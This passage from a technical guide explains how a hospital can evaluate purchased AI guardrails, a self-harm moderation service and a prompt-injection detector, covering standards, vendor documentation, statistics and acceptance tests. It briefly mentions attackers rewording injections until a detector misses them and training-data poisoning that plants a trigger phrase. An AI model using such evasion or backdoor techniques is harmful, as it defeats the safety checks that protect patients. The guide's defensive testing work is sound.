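The section on vendor products says that the principles of model risk management still apply when a bank buys a model, even though it may never see the underlying code, data or methods. The bank or an outside party should validate the product. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. The bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes to check whether it remains accurate and fit for its purpose. If the bank has customised the model, it should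 document and justify the adjustments and evaluate them during validation.

Unlike the new vendor section, SR 11-7 told banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable or the vendor stopped supporting it. The hospital should still follow the older advice, because suppliers often retire AI models.

The new guidance isn't enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving, but covers other AI models. The guidance could therefore apply to the classifier that screens messages for a bank's customer chatbot but not to the chatbot itself.

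Some guardrails are hard to categorize. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that does a classifier's job but generates its verdict as text. Even if the guidance excludes it as a generative model, regulators expect the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls. A bank would be sensible to validate Llama Guard as it would any other classifier, because a missed item does the same damage however the model produces its answer.

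### The routes side by side

| Route | What must the integrator show? | Who may show it? | What if the supplier won't open its records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, SOUP | The component meets the device's requirements, and its known anomalies and changes create no unacceptable risk | The device manufacturer | The manufacturer can proceed on its own tests and risk analysis |
| FDA, Enhanced level | The software is tested and its risks are controlled, the development methods were suitable and support will continue | The manufacturer, using the supplier's documents; the supplier can file secrets with the FDA | Use may be inappropriate if the remaining risk is also unacceptable |
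| ISO 26262-8, component qualification | The component meets its specification and suits the intended use | The integrator, with or without the supplier | The integrator must produce the missing evidence or choose another route |
| ISO 26262, element out of context | The supplier's assumptions hold in this vehicle | The supplier for the component, the integrator for the assumptions | The route fails without the assumptions and safety evidence |
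| ISO scheme for pre-existing software | Process uncertainty and complexity are low enough, or extra measures make up for them | The integrator | The process grade gets worse, which can rule out complex software |
| IEC 61508 | One of the three routes, plus a safety manual | The supplier or integrator, subject to assessment | Only proof from past use may remain |
| Nuclear dedication | Each critical characteristic is acceptable | The buyer or a specialist firm | Other methods must cover the gap, or the buyer rejects the item |
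| SR 26-2, vendor models | The model is sound, accurate and still fit for its purpose | The bank or an outside validator | The bank relies more on testing and monitoring the outputs |

The routes that let a supplier keep its records closed require the buyer to do more testing and monitoring. That trade-off is reasonable for the hospital, provided that its tests are as informative about a classifier as a device maker's tests are about an operating system.

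### What carries over to a learned classifier

The established methods were developed to deal with faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented, meaning that it deals with hazards from malfunctions. A classifier's ordinary misses aren't malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800 now gives carmakers further guidance by adapting ISO 26262 and a companion standard to AI components, but most of the routes above depend on four older assumptions.

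**A complete specification.** A programmer can specify the correct output of a dosage calculator for every permitted weight and concentration, but nobody can specify the correct response to every way of expressing despair. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify the correct behaviour of a learned component. Because no dataset contains every possible input, the specification is always incomplete. The hospital can still state its requirement as a rate, such as detecting 98% of disclosures that meet the clinicians' definition. This requirement is complete enough to test, but it doesn't determine the right score for any new message.

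Even the error rate depends on which messages arrive. The National Academies cite medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used on very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. If the hospital opened a veterans' clinic, its moderation service could make more errors even if its code stayed the same.

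**A list of known defects.** Reviewing a supplier's bug list works because software bugs are limited in number and people can usually reproduce them. At the target recall of 98%, the hospital's service would still miss about 48 disclosures a year. A supplier with a thousand similar customers would have about 48,000 misses a year to list, if it could find them. Retraining the model to catch one phrase might also make it miss another. A list of weak areas would be more useful to the hospital, such as poor recall in Polish or on messages that mention suicide only indirectly. The hospital should also keep its own record of the misses it finds. The duty to review the supplier's bug list still applies in full to the ordinary software around the model, which can have bugs such as cutting off long messages without warning.

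A guardrail model with fixed weights will normally give the same message the same score when it runs on the same computer with the same settings. Different hardware can change the last decimal places of the score, which matters only for messages very close to the threshold. Repeatability is less certain with a hosted service, because the supplier controls both the hardware and the model.

But repeatability is less useful here than in conventional software. A tester who has checked a dosage calculator at 60 kg and 80 kg, and has seen the formula, has good reason to trust it at 70 kg. According to the National Academies, a learned component needs a similar assumption, that inputs between known examples get suitable answers in between, but some algorithms have difficulty satisfying it. A service that catches "I want to end it" may miss the same message with a spelling mistake. The hospital therefore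 can't treat catching one message as proof that the service will catch similar ones.

Even a carefully measured rate can mislead for the injection detector. An attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until the detector misses it, whereas patients don't choose their words to evade the moderation service. The National Academies report that image classifiers had reached little more than 70% accuracy under attack on an established benchmark. That figure can't be used to predict a precise rate for text, but it is a good reason not to assume that a detector will do as well against attackers as it did on a supplier's test set.

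**A stable version.** Ideally, the FDA says, a device checks at startup that all its software has the right title, version and configuration, and shuts down to a safe state if it doesn't. The hospital can check downloaded weights by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the hash of the file it tested. It can't do this with a hosted service, because it has no file to check. Granlund and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for cloud components in general, because the manufacturer has to ensure that they don't change after validation. Some suppliers partly solve the problem by letting customers pin a version. Giese quotes OpenAI's promise that a pinned, dated version of its language models would keep the same behaviour, although OpenAI later retires such versions. He advises revalidating whenever the version changes.

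The integrator can still use established methods to identify the component, analyse its risks and test the surrounding code. It also needs statistical evidence of how the classifier behaves. If the model is hosted, the integrator needs the supplier's cooperation to know what that evidence applies to.

### Choosing a route for each form of supply

The SOUP route suits a **code library** such as Presidio with few changes. The hospital can pin the version, read the published bug reports and test the pattern-matching rules as it would any other code. It needs to qualify any outside model that Presidio calls separately, using the route that fits how that model is supplied.

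For **downloadable weights**, I would use nuclear-style dedication because it needs the least from the supplier. The hospital has the file, so it can list the critical characteristics, test each one on its own messages and documents, and use the hash to confirm that it runs what it tested. It should still ask for the description of training data and design that Stirbu and colleagues recommend, and test more thoroughly where the answer is vague. If the hospital fine-tunes the model, it becomes a developer as well as a buyer, and should document and justify the changes and evaluate the result again, as the bank guidance recommends for customised models.

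A **hosted service** is closest to a bank's vendor model. The hospital should validate it before use and keep comparing its results with what nurses find, including in a sample of messages that the service didn't flag. It also needs the supplier to identify the version in use and give notice before changing it. Without these, the test results describe the service only at the time of the test. The hospital could then justify relying on it only if it could detect a decline quickly enough to protect patients, or if another layer kept the misses within the limit of 4 a month. If neither is possible, it should choose a downloadable model, even one that scores slightly lower in the supplier's published tests, as long as that model meets the 98% target on the hospital's own messages.

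A **bundled filter** needs a different approach, because the hospital may be unable to replace it or switch it off. The hospital shouldn't count the filter as protection against missed disclosures unless it has tested the filter for that purpose, as it would a hosted service. It still has to consider the harm the filter might do. ISO's requirement that unused functions not interfere with safety fits this case well. A filter meant to keep violent or sexual content out of the assistant could also block a patient's account of an assault, or a psychiatric note like those in Müller's complaint. The hospital should test the complete assistant with the filter running, and send any message the filter blocks to a nurse.

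## What the supplier's documents, certificates and track record prove

The hospital can learn a good deal about a moderation service before testing it, because suppliers describe their models, hold certificates and point to years of use by other customers. Reading this material takes days, while collecting and labelling enough patient messages for a test can take months, so the hospital should read first and drop any product that plainly doesn't fit. It also needs some facts that no test can supply, such as which model a hosted service uses.

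### What to ask for

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) sets out what a cautious buyer should request. The report was written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and draws on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities. It proposes a form, called a system card, that the buyer and supplier fill in together. The performance section covers precision and recall at several thresholds, the thresholds actually in use, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and the rate of incidents in live use. Other sections cover the supply chain, security, ethics and plans for later review.

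For the hospital's moderation service, the requests might be:

| Request | What the hospital can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Intended uses and exclusions | See whether the supplier built the service to find people at risk or to keep content off a platform |
| Category definitions, with examples | Compare them with the clinicians' definition of a disclosure |
| Sources, languages and labelling of the training data | Spot kinds of message that the model has rarely seen |
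| Recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold, with the number of items | See whether the service has come near 98% and 1% on any messages |
| Known failures | Add them to its own test, or arrange another protection |
| Version history | Tell which results and which past use belong to the version on offer |
| Incident history | Learn how the supplier finds out about misses and what it does about them |
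| Subcontractors and underlying models | Find out who else receives patients' text, and whether two products share a model |

The last request matters if the hospital wants a second service as a backup. Two products with different names may call the same underlying model and so tend to miss the same messages.

Powell and Oswald want buyers to separate claims from evidence, because the usual documents mix the two. Many suppliers publish a model card, a short standard description of a model, but one government interviewee complained that people can just write an opinion on it. If a supplier claims that its component "performs well across languages", its recall in Polish on 200 labelled messages would be evidence, and the hospital can ask who labelled them. Powell and Oswald also recommend having one person compile the answers and another judge them.

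They leave open whether a supplier's refusal to name its training data should count as a red flag. For the hospital's moderation service, a refusal is tolerable if the service does well on the hospital's own messages. It is more worrying for the injection detector, because someone who tampers with training data can teach a model to ignore any document that contains a particular phrase. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this unless it happened to include the phrase.

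The proposal has limits as a guide. Powell and Oswald had not tried the card on a real purchase, and they left it to others to write the guidance on what evidence is good enough. They also expected that some buyers would have no relationship with the supplier and would have to gather all the evidence themselves. A hospital that signs up for a moderation service through a website is in that position and has to start with whatever the supplier publishes.

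### What suppliers publish

The two main public documents for the services in this example are OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) and Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its content-safety service, and they contain different kinds of information.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Protecting developers' users and applications from harm | Social media, online shops, games, news and video sites, among others |
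| Self-harm definition | Three categories, one of them for the writer's own acts or intentions | Language about physical actions intended to hurt or kill oneself |
| Training data | General kinds of source | Not described |
| Detection results | One summary figure per category, for text only | None |
| Languages | Accuracy improved across forty; no separate figures | Eight, by name |
| Known weaknesses | Possible bias involving demographic groups | Context, new kinds of content, large volumes, urgent cases |

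Microsoft gives no detection rate because, it says, no accuracy estimate would apply to every use. That is a fair reason not to advertise a single number, but it could still publish results for named test sets. The note is more useful for its warning that the service might not identify content needing immediate action quickly enough to alert moderators, which is what the hospital is buying it to do.

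Microsoft's severity scale rates text from 0 to 6 by how severe the consequences of displaying it would be, rather than by clinical danger. Explicit instructions for self-harm belong at the top, and medical or professional discussion belongs at 0. A patient who writes calmly that she has been saving up her tablets may be in great danger, but her message would be fairly mild on a web page. If the hospital acted only on ratings of 4 and above, it could miss many such messages.

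In the note, Microsoft also limits each request to 1,000 characters and says that shorter text gives more accurate results. The hospital's specification allows messages of up to 8,000 characters, so with Microsoft's limit the hospital would have to split the longest ones into eight or more pieces. It should confirm the current limit before ruling the product out, because suppliers change such settings more often than they update the documentation.

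Microsoft recommends that customers evaluate the service on real data and suggests starting with 50 items per category. That is enough to reveal a serious mismatch, but not to show that the service meets the hospital's target, because even 50 disclosures without a miss would only put the miss rate below about 6%.

For Llama Prompt Guard 2, the downloadable injection detector, Meta publishes recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A buyer can compare that figure directly with a specification, although the attacks in Meta's test set may differ from those in patients' documents. A product's list of categories is sometimes enough to exclude it. Tan and colleagues found no self-harm category for Amazon or Google.

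A supplier may also offer results that another AI model has graded. Microsoft sells such a grader in its Foundry platform for customers to test their own applications. To check it, the company had people and the grader rate the same 500 English texts for each kind of risk on a scale from 0 to 7. It reports a "high rate of approximate matches" for self-harm but gives no percentages. One of its measures counts ratings up to two levels apart as a match, so a text that people rated 4 and the grader rated 2 would count. That difference could decide whether a message reaches a nurse. If a supplier's recall figure is based on a model's labels, the hospital should ask how often clinicians agreed with those labels.

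### OpenAI's figures for self-harm

OpenAI dated its sheet June 2, 2026, but the results come from tests on data available when the company released the model on September 26, 2024. An unchanged model should still get the same results on the same test, so their age isn't a defect in itself. But the results apply only to the version with the release date in its name, and OpenAI notes that they don't cover newer datasets or models.

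The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on a set of labelled items, ranks them by score, and gradually lowers the threshold for flagging. As the threshold falls, the model flags more of the harmful items, which raises recall, and usually more harmless ones too, which tends to lower precision. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of harmful items in the set.

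OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content, 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for self-harm/intent, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The 0.826 figure combines results at every threshold, including many the hospital would never use, so it doesn't mean that the model catches 82.6% of people who disclose an intention to harm themselves.

Suppose two services each screen the hospital's 100,000 messages. The first ranks 194 of the 200 disclosures above every harmless message but puts the other 6 at the bottom. Its area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.97, but it fails the specification because it can't exceed 97% recall without flagging nearly all the harmless messages. The second service, at its chosen threshold, flags 196 disclosures and 998 harmless messages, mixed evenly through the ranking. Its precision is about 16% throughout, so its area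 is only about 0.16, yet it meets both the 98% recall target and the 1% limit on false positives.

The hospital must therefore reject the service with the better score. The area under the precision-recall curve increases with precision at every level of recall, but the hospital has deliberately accepted low precision to avoid missing patients.

The result also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, because that share affects precision. If one item in five were a disclosure, the second service's precision at the same threshold would be 96% instead of 16%, and its area would probably be far higher. OpenAI doesn't give the share for any category, or the number of items. A reader therefore can't conclude that the model is worse at finding self-harm instructions than self-harm intent, because the lower figure for instructions might only mean that they were rarer in the test.

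The sheet also doesn't give recall, a false positive rate or the threshold for a positive flag. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes an image that the service flagged for violence with a score of about 0.35. A single forum post is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that the threshold is 0.5. The hospital should set its own threshold on the scores and test it.

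The test material also differed from patients' mail. OpenAI used its own test set, drawn from public data, along with collections of tweets, posts from a white-supremacist forum, erotic Reddit comments and toxic online comments. None of the other collections was assembled to find patients at risk of suicide, so the self-harm figures presumably come from OpenAI's own set. The table covers only text, although the self-harm categories also apply to images.

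The definitions in the sheet are more useful to the hospital than the scores. OpenAI counts eating disorders as self-harm, so flagging a message about purging would be correct under its definition but might be a false alarm under the clinicians' definition. The clinicians might count "I can't see the point of going on" as a disclosure, but it might fall outside OpenAI's self-harm/intent category because the writer states no intention. Because of these differences, the model's recall at the hospital could be higher or lower than any OpenAI test would show.

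A useful reply from the supplier would be much shorter than the sheet. It could define its terms and report that, at a threshold of 0.2, this version flagged 294 of 300 disclosures and 90 of 10,000 harmless messages, a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. With 6 misses in 300, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4%, and the supplier's messages might be easier to classify than the hospital's. Even so, these results would give the hospital good reason to go on to its own test.

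### Certificates and audits

A SOC 2 report describes an independent auditor's examination of how a service company controls its systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might pick 25 software changes and check that someone approved each one before release.

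This matters to the hospital because the service receives what patients write about their health. A Type 2 report can also support the supplier's account of how it controls changes. But the hospital should read the report itself and check whether it covers the moderation service, which subcontractors it leaves out and what exceptions the auditor found.

Processing integrity concerns whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time, judged against the supplier's own commitments. It is the criterion most easily mistaken for detection quality. A supplier that promises a valid score for every message within a second can keep that promise even if its service misses one disclosure in ten.

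ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects, monitors its systems and corrects problems. The organisation chooses its own objectives, and the standard sets no minimum recall. A certified supplier may well be more likely to have measured recall and to answer questions about it. But the certificate doesn't show what the recall is, and two certified suppliers could have very different miss rates.

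The hospital should also ask who issued the certificate. Certifiers can be accredited, which means a national body has checked their competence. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

A supplier audit could give more direct evidence of detection performance than either document. An auditor with full access could read the labelled test set, see how labellers treated borderline messages and recalculate recall at the operating threshold. But most supplier audits concentrate on procedures, such as whether the company reviews its models before release and follows up complaints. Even a recalculated recall would apply only to the supplier's test messages, so the hospital would still need to measure recall on its own messages.

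Getting access for an inspection is also difficult. OpenAI provides its moderation model free, with a rate limit, and a customer who pays nothing has little leverage to demand an inspection. Powell and Oswald suggest that a supplier worried about trade secrets could let an independent auditor examine them in a controlled setting. A hospital would need to write the right to such an audit into its contract.

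It would also need to find someone competent to do the work. In September 2025, Britain's technology department, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which identifies weaknesses in the market for independent AI checks, including their quality, a shortage of skills and assurance firms' limited access to information. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government judged the market too young for it to set general requirements for certifying these firms. It chose to develop the profession first, through a consortium and a skills framework. It also plans to map good practice on the information that developers give to the people checking their systems.

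The consortium had begun to divide the work by June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute work on measurement. techUK, a trade association, leads the industry advisory group. This work may eventually make it easier for a hospital to hire a good auditor, but it does not require a supplier to disclose its guardrail's recall.

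### The argument from past use

A supplier with little documentation can still argue that a hospital shouldn't demand more evidence when thousands of companies have relied on its service for years without trouble. The proven-in-use route in IEC 61508 accepts a version of this argument, but only under strict conditions.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence a user needs. The user must have a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, records of hours in use and software revisions, and evidence that the earlier application is clearly comparable. The policy also requires evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, and proof that someone regularly reviews the reliability data. So a user who relies on a proven-in-use claim still has to examine how the supplier works.

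The documents differ on how closely the earlier use must match the new one. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints a 2005 IEC summary, under which the earlier conditions had to be the same or "sufficiently close", and a user could cover any differences with analysis and tests. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification for reused software, is stricter. It requires an identical demand profile, and the inputs the software will meet must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use. IEC also limits such claims to the two lowest safety integrity levels, SIL 1 and SIL 2.

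If the conditions hold, the arithmetic is the same as the rule of three. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these numbers of demands without a failure:

| Acceptable chance of failure per demand | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
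| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

IEC 61508 sets its own requirement at the strict end of each level's range. As Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains, SIL 2 therefore takes 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence. For a function that faces about one demand a year, that converts to 3,000 demands. (The article prints 30,000, but its own division gives 3,000.)

The formula also works when the records contain failures, but the factor of 3 for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two. To show a miss rate below 2%, the hospital would need records of 150 disclosures with no misses, about 240 with one miss or about 315 with two.

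Those numbers are small. The hospital alone receives 150 disclosures in a little over three weeks, and a popular service must receive that many in a very short time. The conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood attach to the table are a bigger obstacle to a proven-in-use argument for a moderation service than volume, which is rarely the problem. They report that developers often want to "put in the numbers" without checking the conditions.

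One condition for relying on an operating record is that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not merely similar, and give the example of software with a maintenance mode. The software stops performing its normal function when it receives a certain combination of inputs known only to the maker's engineers. The record looks perfect because that combination never occurred in the operating history, but the software will fail repeatedly for a new customer whose data occasionally includes it.

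For the hospital, Polish messages could be such a case. If earlier customers wrote only in English and Spanish, their experience is no evidence of how the service would handle the 10 Polish disclosures a month. A service that missed all 10 could have at most 95% recall at the hospital, however well it had done elsewhere. A large moderation service also probably gets most of its traffic from forums, games and chatbots, where people write about suicide differently than they would to a ward.

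The probability of failure must also stay constant. Past use therefore can't support a simple claim about the injection detector's reliability, because attackers learn which wordings get through and repeat them. Each new version of either product also needs its own track record. If the supplier replaced the model in May, the messages screened before then count only towards the old model's record.

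Perfect failure detection is the most troublesome condition. Ladkin and Littlewood require a record of every failure, including those that another event has hidden. Analog Devices considers this unrealistic even for industrial equipment, because other parts of the system can hide a failure, users don't report minor ones, and software faults may vanish before anyone can reproduce them.

A missed disclosure is even easier to overlook. A nurse who finds one in the ordinary queue may phone the patient but not think to tell the supplier. If the patient comes to harm, staff may not connect it with a message that the assistant answered politely. Often the patient gets through the crisis and nobody learns that the service missed the disclosure.

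Suppose a supplier advertises that it has screened a billion messages and received only 40 complaints about missed disclosures. If disclosures are as common in those messages as in the hospital's mail, there were 2 million of them. The expected number of complaints is 2,000,000 × m × q, where m is the miss rate and q is the share of misses that customers report, so 40 complaints imply that m × q is 1 in 50,000. That fits a service that misses 2% of disclosures and whose customers report one miss in 1,000. It fits equally well with a service that misses 10% and whose customers report one in 5,000. Only the first service meets the hospital's target, since the second misses five times as many patients as the target allows.

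Even ten billion messages wouldn't be enough to work out m, because more traffic only gives a more precise value for the product of m and q. The supplier also needs separate information about q. An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence, because customers may have no way to notice failures.

Past use is much better evidence about failures that customers do notice. If the service goes down, returns malformed results or takes thirty seconds to answer, their applications break and they complain. A long record with few outages is a fair reason to expect 99.9% availability, if the supplier hasn't changed the system much. The hospital can use such a record to decide how much to test the connection and error handling, without changing the recall requirement.

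A track record could provide evidence about recall if an earlier customer had looked for misses. The hospital should ask the supplier to name a customer with similar messages who has read a random sample of the unflagged ones. It should then ask that customer how many messages they read, which version they used and how they defined a disclosure. The sample has to be large because, at 90% recall, only about one in 4,900 of the hospital's own unflagged messages contains a disclosure. A customer who read 500 and found no disclosures would have learned very little about the miss rate.

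## Testing a moderation or injection-detection service for your own use

Suppose the hospital has found a newer version of its moderation service with promising documentation. It still needs an acceptance test to learn whether this version catches 98% of its own patients' disclosures while flagging at most 1% of harmless messages. Clinicians label a set of real messages, the service screens them, and the hospital compares the error rates with limits it set beforehand.

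### The procedure

1. Write down the pass rule before running anything. It should name the version and settings, the clinicians' definition of a disclosure, and the number of misses and false alarms the hospital will accept.
2. Draw messages at random from several months of real traffic. Leave the spelling as patients typed it, and count at most one disclosure per patient, so that the trials are independent.
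3. Collect rare and difficult cases separately, such as Polish messages, indirect statements, very long messages and disclosures that the old version missed.
4. Have two clinicians label every possible disclosure without seeing the service's scores or each other's labels. A third settles disagreements.
5. Split the messages by date. Use the earlier ones to set the threshold and the later ones to measure, with no patient in both parts.
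6. Freeze the threshold, then run the later messages once through the whole assistant. Any disclosure that doesn't reach the nurse's urgent queue counts as a miss.
7. Report the counts overall and by language, age group and message length. Keep the raw scores, the date and any version number the supplier returned.

Tan and colleagues also split their data by time when they tested their classifier for the Singapore government. A split by time is closer to real use than a random split, because the service will always check messages that patients wrote after the hospital chose its threshold.

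Most groups will be too small to support a separate pass or fail result, so the hospital should report the uncertainty with each count. If the service catches 28 of 30 Polish disclosures, its recall in the sample is 93%, but its true recall in Polish could be as low as 80%.

### How many disclosures the test needs

For 95% confidence that recall is at least 98%, the rule of three gives about 150 disclosures without a miss, and the exact number is 149. The hospital can also allow a miss or two if it tests more disclosures:

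| Misses allowed | Disclosures needed | Chance of passing if true recall is 98% | If it is 99% | If it is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 5% | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 5% | 39% | 79% |

A service with 99% recall, which is better than the hospital requires, would fail the smallest test nearly four times in five. To give that service an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need a test with about 900 disclosures. The 313-disclosure test is a reasonable compromise if the candidate's recall seems to be well above 98%.

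The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. If it began with 149, went on to 236 after one miss, and then to 313 after a second, a service with exactly 98% recall would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%, because it would have three chances to pass.

Disclosures make up 0.2% of the hospital's mail, so finding 149 of them requires a random sample of about 74,500 messages, and finding 313 requires about 156,500. At ten seconds per message, a trained reader would need 207 or 435 hours, or roughly five to eleven weeks of full-time work. This is expensive, but not out of the question for a service meant to prevent suicides.

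The limit on false positives is much easier to check. If the service flags 20 or fewer of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless messages, its false positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Enriched samples

Most teams won't read 74,500 messages to find disclosures, so they narrow the search, for example by looking for certain words or reading only the messages that some detector has flagged. This is called enriched sampling, and it tends to make a service look better than it is, because messages that are easy to find are usually easy to classify. In the extreme case, a hospital that tests a service only on disclosures the same service has flagged will measure a recall of 100%.

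The hospital can correct for this if it knows how it sampled. Suppose it takes one month's 100,000 messages and pools the 10,000 that the candidate, a word list or another detector flags. Staff read the whole pool and find 190 disclosures, of which the candidate flagged 188. They also read a random tenth of the other 90,000 messages and find one more disclosure, which the candidate must have missed.

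Corrected for sampling, the estimate is 188 out of 200, or 94%. A simple count gives 188 out of 191, or 98.4%, which looks like a pass, but it counts the last disclosure only once. That disclosure came from a one-in-ten sample, so it represents about ten.

That estimate is very rough, because finding one disclosure in a one-in-ten sample is consistent with anything from 1 to about 55 in the unread pile. If the sample had none, there could still be as many as 30. The hospital can narrow this range only by reading much more of the pile, which means doing most of the work it was trying to avoid.

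An enriched sample is therefore better for rejecting a service than for accepting one. If the candidate misses 15 of the 190 disclosures in the pool, the hospital can reject it without further testing, since the rest of its mail is unlikely to be easier. Enriched cases are also good enough for choosing a threshold. The hospital should use a random sample for the final measurement.

Some kinds of enrichment make a service look worse. For example, disclosures that staff remember because the old version missed them are harder to detect than average, so the hospital should report results on them separately.

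Enrichment also makes precision meaningless, because the team has decided how common the harmful items are. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people thinking about suicide, and deliberately favoured severity levels that were scarce in their collection. The most severe of their four levels made up 41% of the posts. They warn against using these proportions to predict how many alerts a service would raise.

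### Labels that can support a 98% target

With a target this high, a few wrong labels can decide the result. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health-technology company where most of them work. For one of their two test sets, two clinicians checked the existing labels on 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset and changed 55 (7%). If even 2% of the hospital's "disclosures" were actually harmless, a perfect service could appear to miss 2%.

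Researchers usually report the agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians in Nelson and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.99 on the other test set, which had 1,800 simulated messages. But 91% of the crisis messages in that set were explicit, such as "I want to kill myself", so agreement on the hospital's real mail will probably be lower.

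Kappa can also look low when raters hardly disagree. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a study of injection detectors, had two raters judge whether each of 200 prompts was harmless. They agreed on 199, but kappa was only 0.85 because nearly all the prompts were harmless. The hospital should also report the percentage of items on which its raters agree.

One psychiatrist labelled all 516 posts for Krishnan and colleagues. Two others then labelled 20 of them using only the written definitions, with no training, and no two raters differed by more than one level. Twenty posts are too few to show that the other 496 labels are sound, as the researchers acknowledge. But the method is worth copying on a larger scale, because it tests whether the definitions work for clinicians who didn't write them.

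A trained reader can go through all 156,500 messages and pass only the doubtful ones to the two clinicians. The hospital should slip some known disclosures into the reader's batches to see how many the reader misses, since people become less attentive when only two messages in a thousand matter.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the earlier part of the hospital's data contains 200 disclosures and 3,000 harmless messages, and the candidate performs like this:

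| Threshold | Disclosures caught, of 200 | Harmless messages flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 186 (93%) | 6 (0.2%) |
| 0.20 | 196 (98%) | 12 (0.4%) |
| 0.10 | 199 (99.5%) | 18 (0.6%) |
| 0.05 | 200 (100%) | 45 (1.5%) |

The hospital should choose a threshold of 0.10, which leaves a margin on both the recall target and the false-alarm limit. A threshold of 0.20 seems to meet the recall target exactly, but a service with a true recall of 98% has only a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. At 0.05, the service would raise about 1,500 false alarms a month, which exceeds the limit of 1,000.

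The hospital then needs fresh messages, because luck partly determines which setting looks best on one set. Suppose it tries twenty combinations of categories and thresholds on the same 149 disclosures, and each has a true recall of 97%. Each combination has about a 1% chance of catching all 149. The hospital would pick one that did, and the chance that at least one does could be as high as 20%.

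A threshold that works well for one version of a detector may be useless for the next. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold on their tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five detectors performed about equally well on ordinary test items. The hospital therefore has to set the threshold again whenever the model changes.

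*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft's and Amazon's services don't return a confidence score. Microsoft's returns a few severity levels instead, so the hospital can test each level as a cutoff but can't set one in between, even if none of them meets both limits.

### What independent evaluations found

Several research groups have tested commercial moderation services alongside other guardrails. Their results can help the hospital choose candidates, but the study designs vary widely.

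Kang and colleagues compared 19 guardrails. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. Language models wrote texts that broke a rule, and then a harmless counterpart to each. Both versions discuss the same subject, which makes the test difficult.

Choi and colleagues built their specialised test from 2,275 items in finance, medicine and law. Three models from different developers labelled the items, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose exactly the same category. Bank employees on the research team then checked the financial items, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

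Tan and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every service and counted a text as flagged if any relevant category exceeded it. Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's yes-or-no flag. The table shows percentages for recall and scores out of 100 for F1:

| Test | Measure | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, messaging platforms | Recall | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Kang and colleagues, finance | Recall | 9 | 0 | 53 |
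| Kang and colleagues, cybersecurity | Recall | 47 | 2 | 80 |
| Choi and colleagues, finance | F1 | 0 | 6 | Not tested |
| Choi and colleagues, law | F1 | 1 | 19 | Not tested |
| Tan and colleagues, Singapore English | F1 | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| Tan and colleagues, Tamil | F1 | 7 | 49 | Not supported |
| Nelson and colleagues, simulated crises | Recall | 42 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nelson and colleagues, NVIDIA messages | Recall | 88 | Not tested | Not tested |

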